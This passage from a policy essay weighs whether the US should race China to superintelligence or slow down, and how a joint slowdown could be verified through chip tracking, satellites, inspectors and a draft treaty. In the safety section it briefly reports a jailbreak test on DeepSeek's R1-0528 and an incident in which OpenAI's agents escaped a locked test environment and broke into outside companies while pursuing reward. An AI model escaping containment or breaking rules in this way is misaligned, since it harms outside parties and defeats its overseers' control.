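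### Would the first country to arrive dominate?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a superiority great enough for "complete world domination". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that reaching AGI first is enough to gain one. They imagine AI improving through a series of levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the leading country would also have to be far ahead.

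A lead of a given number of months gives a country a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, a country that leads by *L* months is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d*. A seven-month lead is a factor of about 1.5 if capability doubles every year, 11 if it doubles every two months and 128 if it doubles every month. A lead of a few months could therefore be decisive only if progress were extremely fast.

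Arbel and Tokson think progress that fast is unlikely to last. Research usually brings diminishing returns, and even a self-improving AI would need chips, factories and electricity. These limits are a reason to doubt the most extreme scenarios. But AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and nobody can rule out a period of very rapid progress, when a lead would matter most.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that a country could win the AI race permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Otherwise the rival can keep catching up, and AI knowledge spreads quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later.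 Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last for decades. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the finest chips last because these technologies depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy.

A country that fell behind could also steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of cybersecurity whose top level would keep out a determined and well-funded state. Most experts put AI companies at level two or three, and moving up to four or five would take much more than a few months. If theft failed, the country could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

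If leads are short-lived, the US has less to fear from a Chinese lead. But an American lead would be short-lived too, which weakens Aschenbrenner's plan to build one and use part of it to work on safety. China might also guard its discoveries better than American companies have guarded theirs, in which case a Chinese lead could last longer than an American one.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes the claim about nuclear weapons in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that to disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate its chances. The defender could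 also add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks or, as a colleague suggested to Fearon, move submarines into large lakes. Even if the attacker had a perfect missile shield, smugglers could bring in small bombs by land or sea. Fearon thinks only something close to mind control would overcome these obstacles.

If he is right, a China with superintelligence still couldn't invade the US, just as the US can't invade North Korea, which has 7% of the US population. But his argument applies mostly to the vital interests of countries with nuclear weapons. He accepts that whoever first makes good use of advanced AI in conventional forces might seize territory that matters less to a nuclear opponent. One of his examples is China disabling American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Countermeasures also take time to build, and a country that suddenly fell behind might not have enough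 time.

Fearon's argument also weakens part of the case for racing. Aschenbrenner proposes that once the US is clearly going to win, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and the spread of weapons. If superintelligence cannot overcome a nuclear-armed state, Beijing could refuse and keep building its own dangerous system. The plan also relies on a political forecast, and in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's predictions about political coalitions less convincing than those about computing and energy.

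Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Anyone who rejects Fearon's limits for that reason should also doubt that the winner could control what it built. Fearon says he has no considered view on loss of control.

### Does racing or slowing make war more likely?

An AI race could lead to war before any country wins the race. Rendall and colleagues warn that both sides might expect to win a war, because governments cannot measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles and aircraft. Faster weapons would give leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear power that was losing ground might let machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Katzke and Futerman describe the most serious danger, which is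 an attack by the country that fears being left behind.

Rendall and colleagues say such an attack might not happen, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous. But the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and governments might take a similar risk if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the US and China could already go to war over it.

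Commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes a dilemma for those who want to win the race. If advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, and if it undermines deterrence, it endangers everyone regardless of who wins. The dilemma leaves out smaller stakes such as Taiwan, but it does show that the people who expect the most from winning should also expect the most dangerous race. Aschenbrenner agrees that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", at least initially. RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race driven by belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage would itself threaten American security.

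Prasad and Welch, by contrast, fear that slowing would lead to war. The two arguments are compatible, because in both a government attacks when it expects its position to get worse. China would expect this in an all-out race, or if a long pause let it catch up but Beijing thought the US would soon restart and pull away. A modest slowdown that kept the US ahead would give China less reason to think it had to attack now or lose its chance. The risk of war is therefore a stronger argument against an all-out race than for a long unilateral pause.

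### Would a Chinese system be less safe?

Safety tests provide some evidence that American models are harder to misuse. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tried a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, on DeepSeek's R1-0528. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises Anthropic's May essay. Another assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons less often than leading American models did. Anthropic competes with both companies and wants tighter controls on China. R1-0528 also dates from May 2025, so these results may not describe the newest Chinese models. Even so, the gap in the jailbreak test is very large. Open weights add to the risk of misuse, because anyone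 who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

These tests measure whether a user can get a model to help with something harmful, not whether its developer can control it. A model could refuse every request for a bioweapon and still escape from a locked test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into outside companies in July. Rendall and colleagues cite that incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident is a reason not to assume that an American system would be under control. It does not show that American developers are more careless than Chinese ones, since more capable models can cause more trouble and companies differ in how much they disclose.

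The rules in both countries also leave large gaps. On returning to office, Trump cancelled the Biden administration's requirement that AI companies report basic safety information to the government. California, New York and Illinois have since passed transparency laws. Amodei, whose company supported them, now thinks transparency is not enough. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for dangers such as loss of control, and the government to be able to block their release. China requires security assessments for some public AI services, but its frameworks on loss of control are only guidance. Neither country requires developers to prove that they can control a powerful system before they train it.

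The evidence therefore supports the claim that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but it is little help in judging whether a Chinese developer would be more likely to lose control of a superintelligence. In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe was 10% if the US won and 15% if China won. Nobody has data to show how large the real difference is, or even that it favours the US.

### How much danger would a slowdown remove?

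Losing control of an AI system would harm Americans whether it was built in California or Beijing, so the US benefits from anything that makes Chinese AI safer. Grace used this point to construct an example in which a country's best choice is to let a worse rival win.

In her model, two developers divide their effort between safety and speed. With no safety work, the winner's system has a 7% chance of destroying the world and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Suppose the developers are the US and China, and that China does no safety work and has a 5% chance of spoiling the result even if its system works as intended. If the US does no safety work either, each has a 50% chance of winning. If the US works only on safety, China is sure to win, but half the benefit of the American work carries over to the Chinese system.

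On a scale where a very good future is worth 1 and anything else roughly 0, if both countries race, an American win is worth 0.86 and a Chinese win is worth 0.86 × 0.95, or about 0.82, for an average of 0.84. If the US works only on safety, China wins with half the risk, and the result is worth 0.93 × 0.95, or about 0.88, so the US does better by losing this way than by racing.

The result depends heavily on two of the numbers. Racing becomes the better choice if less than about a sixth of the benefit of American safety work reaches China, or if a Chinese system that works as intended is worth less than 0.86 on average, instead of the assumed 0.95. Many people who fear permanent dictatorship would put that value well below 0.86. Rendall and colleagues point out that sharing safety work with a rival is at least realistic, since the US gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about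 devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Supporters of racing also reply that slowing AI would slow safety research, because researchers need powerful models to study and increasingly use AI in their work. If safety advances only as fast as capability, a slowdown postpones the danger without reducing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if a developer would lose too much by stopping when a model fails them. And laws, public debate and agreements to prevent war take time however good the AI is.

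This answer works better for pacing than for a full pause. During a pause, researchers could learn a lot from existing models at first, but they would probably learn less over time, while China kept catching up.

### Same facts, opposite conclusions

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are determined critics of racing, but they hesitate over what the US should do if China races regardless. The payoffs they use imply that a country should race if its rival is certain to, as in both of the standard games. They decline to endorse that conclusion, partly because human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, and their payoffs don't account for that possibility.

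The answer depends mainly on how likely loss of control is, how much of that danger a slowdown would remove, and how bad and how lasting Chinese primacy would be. The table uses illustrative figures and assumes that an American slowdown raises China's chance of arriving first by 20 percentage points. For simplicity, it leaves out any harm from temporary Chinese primacy. The last column shows how many times worse than permanent Chinese rule loss of control would have to be to justify the US slowing down alone.

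| Probability of loss of control | Share of it that slowing removes | Chance that Chinese primacy becomes permanent | How many times worse loss of control must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 3 |
| 30% | 20% | 30% | 1 |
| 2% | 20% | 30% | 15 |
| 10% | 2% | 30% | 30 |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.5 |

In the top row, slowing lowers the probability of losing control by 2 percentage points (20% of 10%) and raises the probability of permanent Chinese rule by 6 points (30% of 20).

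Two readers could both accept the top row and assume that losing control means extinction, yet disagree about whether the US should slow. One thinks extinction is ten times as bad as permanent dictatorship, because it ends every human life and prevents all future ones, while people under a dictatorship can still have lives worth living. This reader concludes that the US should slow. The other thinks extinction is only twice as bad, because nobody under the dictatorship could ever again resist the government, and concludes that the US should race. Better evidence about chips or Chinese policy would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about values.

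Most of the public dispute is about facts. Nobody can yet settle how quickly AI will improve itself, whether nuclear deterrence would survive, how careful Chinese developers are, or what safety researchers could do with an extra year, but evidence could change people's minds about these questions. People also disagree about values, and evidence cannot settle how bad oppression is compared with extinction, whether future people count as much as those alive today, or whether an American government should give foreigners' lives the same weight as Americans'.

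Grace describes asking friends whether foreign values are worse than local ones, given that any humans with access to vast intelligence might create something close to a utopia. Her friends replied that the other side might be more foolish, or might permanently impose whatever it wanted at the time. This disagreement is partly about facts (how China would use its power) and partly about values (which futures are good).

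An American victory could also end in dictatorship. Amodei warns that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and suggests giving judges or a legal panel the power to switch such weapons off. Suppose an American victory had a 10% chance of leading to a permanent dictatorship as bad as permanent Chinese rule. In the top row of the table, slowing alone would then raise the probability of permanent dictatorship by 4 points instead of 6. The threshold would fall from 3 to 2, so the reader who thought extinction twice as bad as dictatorship would no longer have a reason to prefer racing.

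## Could a joint slowdown be verified?

A joint slowdown would largely spare the US the choice between losing control of AI and letting China take the lead, but according to premise 4, no enforceable agreement could bring one about. That premise combines a political claim, that Beijing would refuse to sign, with a claim about verification. How good verification has to be depends on how much a country would lose if the other cheated, so in the trust game, the confidence the US needed ranged from 11% to 72%.

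### What an agreement could limit

An agreement could limit the chips each country has, the size of its training runs, the capabilities of its models or the rate at which its AI improves itself.

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to check. They are physical objects that only a few factories can make, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations. Someone who knows how many chips a data centre has and how long they ran can work out the maximum FLOP they could have performed, but needs access to the site to learn what the chips computed.

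Capabilities matter most, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would have preferred to limit them in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They limited computation instead, measured in FLOP, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A developer could also hide its best model from testers. A limit on the rate of self-improvement would be even harder to verify, because the rate has no agreed unit and the work happens on companies' own computers.

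Most proposals therefore start with chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides verification into three tasks: watching the chips that a country has declared, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding existing chips that a country has hidden. The proposals cover declared chips in the most detail, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first on hidden ones.

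### Finding the chips

The supply chain for new chips is very narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these sites could record each AI chip and follow it to a declared data centre. If they could not track a factory's output, the parties could halt production there. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, and that a secret factory for frontier chips will be impossible for some years because it would be too large and complex. The tracking would have to include China's own chipmakers, whose factories American officials know less well than TSMC's.

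Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its list of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Others are more optimistic. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In their summary of it, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. But if there are 20 million chips, the other 1% is still 200,000. China's inventory would be especially awkward to check. Many of its Nvidia chips were smuggled in, so sales records do not show where they went, and Beijing would have to admit to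 having chips that American law forbade it to buy.

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers that are very unusual on a building that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. In a test, one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below. That sample is tiny, and intelligence agencies may do much better.

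Electricity records are of limited help. A power company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but it could come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The world also has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size, most of which have nothing to do with frontier AI.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. One of the main challenges of verification, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is that a country can prove it has a data centre by letting inspectors in, but no number of visits will prove that it doesn't have another elsewhere.

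### Telling training from ordinary use

Inspectors who know where a data centre is still need to know what it is doing. Aditya Sinha objected in The New Indian Express that a data centre training its own successor looks, from outside, exactly like one answering questions about recipes. This is mostly true. Large training runs draw high, steady power, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that climate simulations and financial models can look the same, and that no published study has measured how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

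So inspectors have to go inside. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), they could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does something similar at nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A camera can show that a chip is still in its rack, but not what the chip is computing.

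*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could check what a data centre's chips have been used for. The operator declares every job the chips have run, along with the code and data. Inspectors rerun parts of those jobs on a small cluster that both countries trust and compare the results. Power meters and other sensors provide an estimate of how much the whole data centre computed. If the declared jobs account for only 70% of that total, the operator has to explain the other 30%.

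This is one of six methods that Baker and colleagues call layers. The others are devices that intercept data passing between chips, security features that make the chips log their own work, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Each should be able to catch a violation by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

The three technical layers are not ready. An operator might design code and data to pass a check that reruns only part of a job, and nobody has yet built the trusted clusters. Each country would also distrust chips and sensors supplied by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to get around this distrust by recording all data that passes between a cluster and the outside world. Inspectors could later compare those records with the operator's account. The method would not find undeclared chips,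 and somebody would still have to judge whether the recorded work was allowed.

A cruder method is to make it impossible to train large models. With the techniques of 2025, chips needed much faster connections to train a model than to run a finished one. If inspectors required slow cables, a data centre could keep serving customers but couldn't train anything large. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that researchers are finding ways to train over slower connections, so the method may not work for long.

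If other verification methods fail, a country can switch off its chips and let inspectors from the rival state confirm that the chips have no power. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort because it would also end the income from running existing models. Verification is therefore possible even with poor technology, but it would be more expensive, and governments would have to be frightened enough to accept the lost income.

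### People who would know

Someone working inside an AI company might be able to tell how capable a model is, or how much of the company's research its AI is doing, which sensors do not reveal. Embedded evaluators are outside experts with access like that of employees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, considers them the key to verifying any commitment to pacing, and Anthropic has accepted them voluntarily. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go further and place American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations in both countries.

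A secret project would also need staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that the people essential to frontier work number in the hundreds. That is few enough for a foreign intelligence agency to notice if many of them vanished from public life. The treaty would let inspectors interview researchers and track their employment, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

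Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but it is uncertain how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Their effectiveness would probably also differ between the two countries. Hundreds of employees of American AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier statement, but a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners would be taking a much greater risk than they did.

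| Method | Ready now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Yes, with the cooperation of a few companies and governments | Must include Chinese chipmakers |
| Satellites | Yes, for sites above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites |
| Power records | Only as supporting evidence | Many other users look the same |
| Chip counts, cameras and resident inspectors | Yes | Need access, and do not by themselves show what chips compute |
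| Repeating declared jobs, with power and network sensors | No | Cheats may learn to fool the checks |
| Security features inside chips | No; in late 2025, Scher and colleagues expected two to five more years of development | Each side distrusts the other's hardware |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Depend on loyalty and fear |
| Intelligence agencies | Yes | Third countries cannot easily check their findings |

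### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the institute that campaigns for a halt, have drafted an agreement that shows what this would look like in practice. They presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The US and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join.

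| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve it in writing, and it may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would forbid anyone from training another model that large. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

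Scher and colleagues propose requiring each country, within 120 days, to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared site and hand over a register of its chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. They chose this threshold because a cluster of that size could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴.

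Inspectors could stay permanently at declared sites. For suspected secret sites, the treaty allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year in each country, with access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. But an executive council must agree to each inspection, and its first members are the US and China, so China could veto an inspection on Chinese soil. Washington would then have to treat the veto as a sign of cheating. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can draw the same conclusion when a country refuses to cooperate.

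The most controversial part of the treaty is its ban on research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but consider it unavoidable because limiting computing power alone would not be enough. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability level falls by a factor of three every year. The treaty would therefore restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them.

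Inspectors cannot count algorithms, because algorithms are ideas, but they can look for signs that somebody is using new ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors review the code and data of training runs on declared chips. A company that had discovered a forbidden technique on a small secret cluster would probably want to use it on a large declared one, where inspectors could catch it. The review would miss a technique that a country both discovered and used in secret. It would also be of little help against a few people working on a completely different approach to AI with ordinary computers.

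Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under such a treaty the world would forgo useful AI and the US would give up its technological lead. Industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might expose secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom more. They admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps that build confidence.

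One of their assumptions is already out of date. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not seem capable of advancing AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about how finished models were used. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the main reason progress had sped up so much. Existing models running on permitted chips could now do some of the research that the treaty forbids. Scher and colleagues warned that, in that case, inspectors would also have to monitor how models are used, which would be much more intrusive.

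### Amodei's four levels

Few governments would begin with a treaty as strict as that. Amodei's September essay lists four levels of agreement with China, which AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports in order of difficulty:

1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons;
2. tests of new models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body;
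3. a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself;
4. "full pacing", or even a pause, with substantial limits on the overall rate of development.

He has limited hopes for the higher levels. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he considers a global agreement to pause unlikely and expects giving a standards body "real teeth" to be hard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

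The four levels would be in a different order if he had ranked them by how hard they are to verify. A ban on AI-made bioweapons is difficult to check, but it needs less checking because neither country gains much from letting terrorists use its models. Tests before release would work for models that companies want to sell, but would miss any that a company or government kept for its own use, which may be the most dangerous.

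The speed limit is the hardest to verify. Amodei argues that a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." But if self-improvement tripled the speed of research and the agreement held both countries to today's speed, a country that cheated undetected for six months would gain an extra year of progress.

Sinha objects that such a limit requires "a speedometer nobody has built". Amodei has since suggested a rule that is easier to measure, though for American legislation and not for a treaty. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes his proposal that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An evaluator inside the company could compare two dates instead of estimating a rate of progress. Lifland prefers to cap the computing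 power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors can also count. Both rules would still require people inside Chinese companies with access to their records, and somebody would have to decide which computing jobs count as research.

A full pause is simpler to check because any large training run is a violation, and inspectors do not need to judge whether it was too fast. In the strictest version, they only have to confirm that the chips are off. A pause is the hardest of Amodei's levels to negotiate but one of the easier ones to verify, at least at declared sites.

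### How much time would a cheat need?

No system will catch every violation immediately, and it doesn't have to. An agreement is safe if

time to detect the cheating + time to respond < time the cheat needs to gain a decisive edge.

Suppose China hides 10,000 H100s, about the smallest number that satellites can reliably find. Each chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft treaty uses to count operations. At 40% of that speed, which is realistic for training, the cluster would perform about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations a year. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. A secret run of that size would take this cluster eight years, which would give inspectors, spies and disgruntled employees plenty of time to expose it.

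Better algorithms quickly shorten the eight years needed. If the computation needed for the same result falls by a factor of three every year, a cheat who waits two years needs only a ninth as much and can finish the equivalent run in just under 11 months, for a total of less than three years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A single advance of that size would reduce eight years to 13 months.

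| Hidden H100s | Today's algorithms | One year of progress | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 years | 27 years | 9 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 8 years | 2.7 years | 11 months | 3.6 months |
| 100,000 | 9.6 months | 3.2 months | 1 month | 11 days |

The table shows how long a run equivalent to 10²⁷ FLOP would take once the better algorithms were available. Suppose it takes six months to discover a secret site and two more to respond. With today's algorithms, the agreement would be safe against a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, but only by a few weeks. After a year of algorithmic progress, it would be safe against 10,000 chips but not against 100,000. After three years, it would not be safe against 10,000 either, and inspectors would have to look for sites with a few thousand chips, which are much harder to see from space.

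These times may overstate how long inspectors would have. Chips can work about twice as fast at lower precision, and a cheater might improve an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Further training with 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 H100s less than ten months even with today's algorithms. But to gain a decisive edge, the cheater would also need enough chips to run many copies of the model and time to turn it into weapons or economic power.

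Responding to violations has had less attention than detecting them, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave it out of their analysis. The draft treaty begins with diplomacy and sanctions and allows countries to escalate from there. A simpler option for the US would be to start training again. A million H100s could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about a month, so an American industry that had kept its data centres and staff could quickly overtake a small secret project. But that would restart the race that the agreement was meant to stop.

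The same speed makes open withdrawal dangerous. A country with a million declared chips could expel the inspectors and finish a run of that size a month later. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips, so that a country leaving the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because of the cost and instead rely on strong verification and a credible threat of enforcement.

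A complete pause is easier to verify than a supervised slowdown, but more vulnerable to any cheating that inspectors miss. Rodriguez and Cox report that under the plan in *AI 2040*, which lets supervised projects continue at a slower pace, a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with them. In a complete pause, the supervised projects stop too, so even a slow secret project will eventually overtake them.

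Premise 4 is too strong as a claim about what is technically possible. Existing methods could probably police a limit on very large training runs for a year or two, as long as both countries admitted inspectors and chips stayed as scarce as they are now. The premise is more plausible for agreements that must last many years while algorithms keep improving, and even more plausible for a limit on AI self-improvement.

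### How much would each side reveal?

Inspectors who can tell what a data centre is computing can also learn its owner's secrets, and the US has more AI secrets to lose. American officials, who already accuse Chinese companies of copying on an industrial scale, would have to let Chinese inspectors into the buildings where the best American models run.

The US and the Soviet Union had the same difficulty with nuclear tests. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* explains that instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but an inspector sent to find out might also spy. In early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept, not on a scientific calculation. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they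 signed that year left out underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance.

An AI agreement could follow that example and cover only what outsiders can see, such as data centres above 10 megawatts. It would be quick to negotiate and would slow the largest projects. But it would leave a gap, as the 1963 treaty did. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground, and did not sign a treaty limiting the size of those tests until 1974. An AI agreement of this kind would miss activity such as research on better algorithms, which makes small clusters more dangerous every year.

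Amodei models a speed limit on the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Satellites could count the launchers, and each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Sinha objects that a rate of self-improvement is nothing like a missile launcher. The comparison works better for chips. But SALT I didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on to add more. A cap on chips would have the same weakness if each chip could do more every year.

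Later treaties allowed more checking without revealing everything. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors monitor the gates of certain factories for up to 13 years. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, large vehicles as they came out, but could not enter the factories. For AI, the draft treaty would have inspectors read code and data on site and forbid them to take any storage devices away. Baker and colleagues hope that automatic checks will eventually confirm what a chip has done without showing anyone the model.

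According to War on the Rocks, better technology is unlikely to settle the question of verification. Software that is good at spotting violations will also be good at working out a rival's secrets from the same data. If the two countries restrict the data to protect those secrets, they will be less certain about compliance, and opponents at home can use that uncertainty to demand more inspections. Negotiators in 1963 faced a similar problem with far simpler instruments than an AI agreement would need.

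Preparation could make verification easier. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that slowing AI is a good idea, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they say the US should speed up work on verification technology for countries that distrust each other. The cost would be small next to what companies spend on AI. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for a US–China deal would cost less than $10 billion, and that each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1% more.

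A more modest agreement could begin sooner. War on the Rocks discusses one in which the US and China announce every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it, with no limit on how large the runs may be. This would make surprises less likely and give both countries practice at inspection, but it would not slow either of them down. It would appeal most to governments that expect any lead to be temporary, because a government that expects to gain a permanent lead soon has little reason to warn its rival.

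## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

The US and China have reached a few narrow understandings on AI since 2024, but none limits how fast either country may develop it. They have not even agreed to tell each other about their largest training runs.

| Date | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People, not AI, decide whether to use nuclear weapons | AI in warning and targeting systems; all other weapons |
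| September 2026 | Hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | What the dialogue should achieve |
| September 2026 | Set up a communication channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, who answers, and what happens next |
| November 2026 | No major military operation without human involvement, according to Bessent | What "major" and "involvement" mean; there is no written text |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", according to Trump | Everything, including when the two countries will negotiate them |

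### From nuclear weapons to a dialogue

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first of these commitments, not to let machines decide to launch nuclear weapons, in November 2024, according to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on Centrum.cz. Neither had to sacrifice much, because handing that decision to a machine would be risky and would reduce a leader's own power. The commitment doesn't restrict which AI models either country can train.

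Broader talks followed Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* reported that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent did not think there would be such discussions if China were ahead. He wanted to build American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

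*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports an announcement by China's commerce ministry that the first session of the AI dialogue took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. Their seniority helps, but it also exposes the dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips.

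Neither government wanted to discuss a slowdown when Xi came to Washington later that month. Forlini reports in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) that both governments had rejected the idea, and that Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the US needed was a strong and smart president. At the United Nations General Assembly, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for international cooperation on AI. Trump rejected such cooperation in his address to the assembly, according to Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, writing in The Indian Express.

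Before the summit Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, Mint reports. Xi said both countries had the ability and responsibility to make sure AI development "is always under human control". His statement is about who should be in charge and doesn't call for slower progress.

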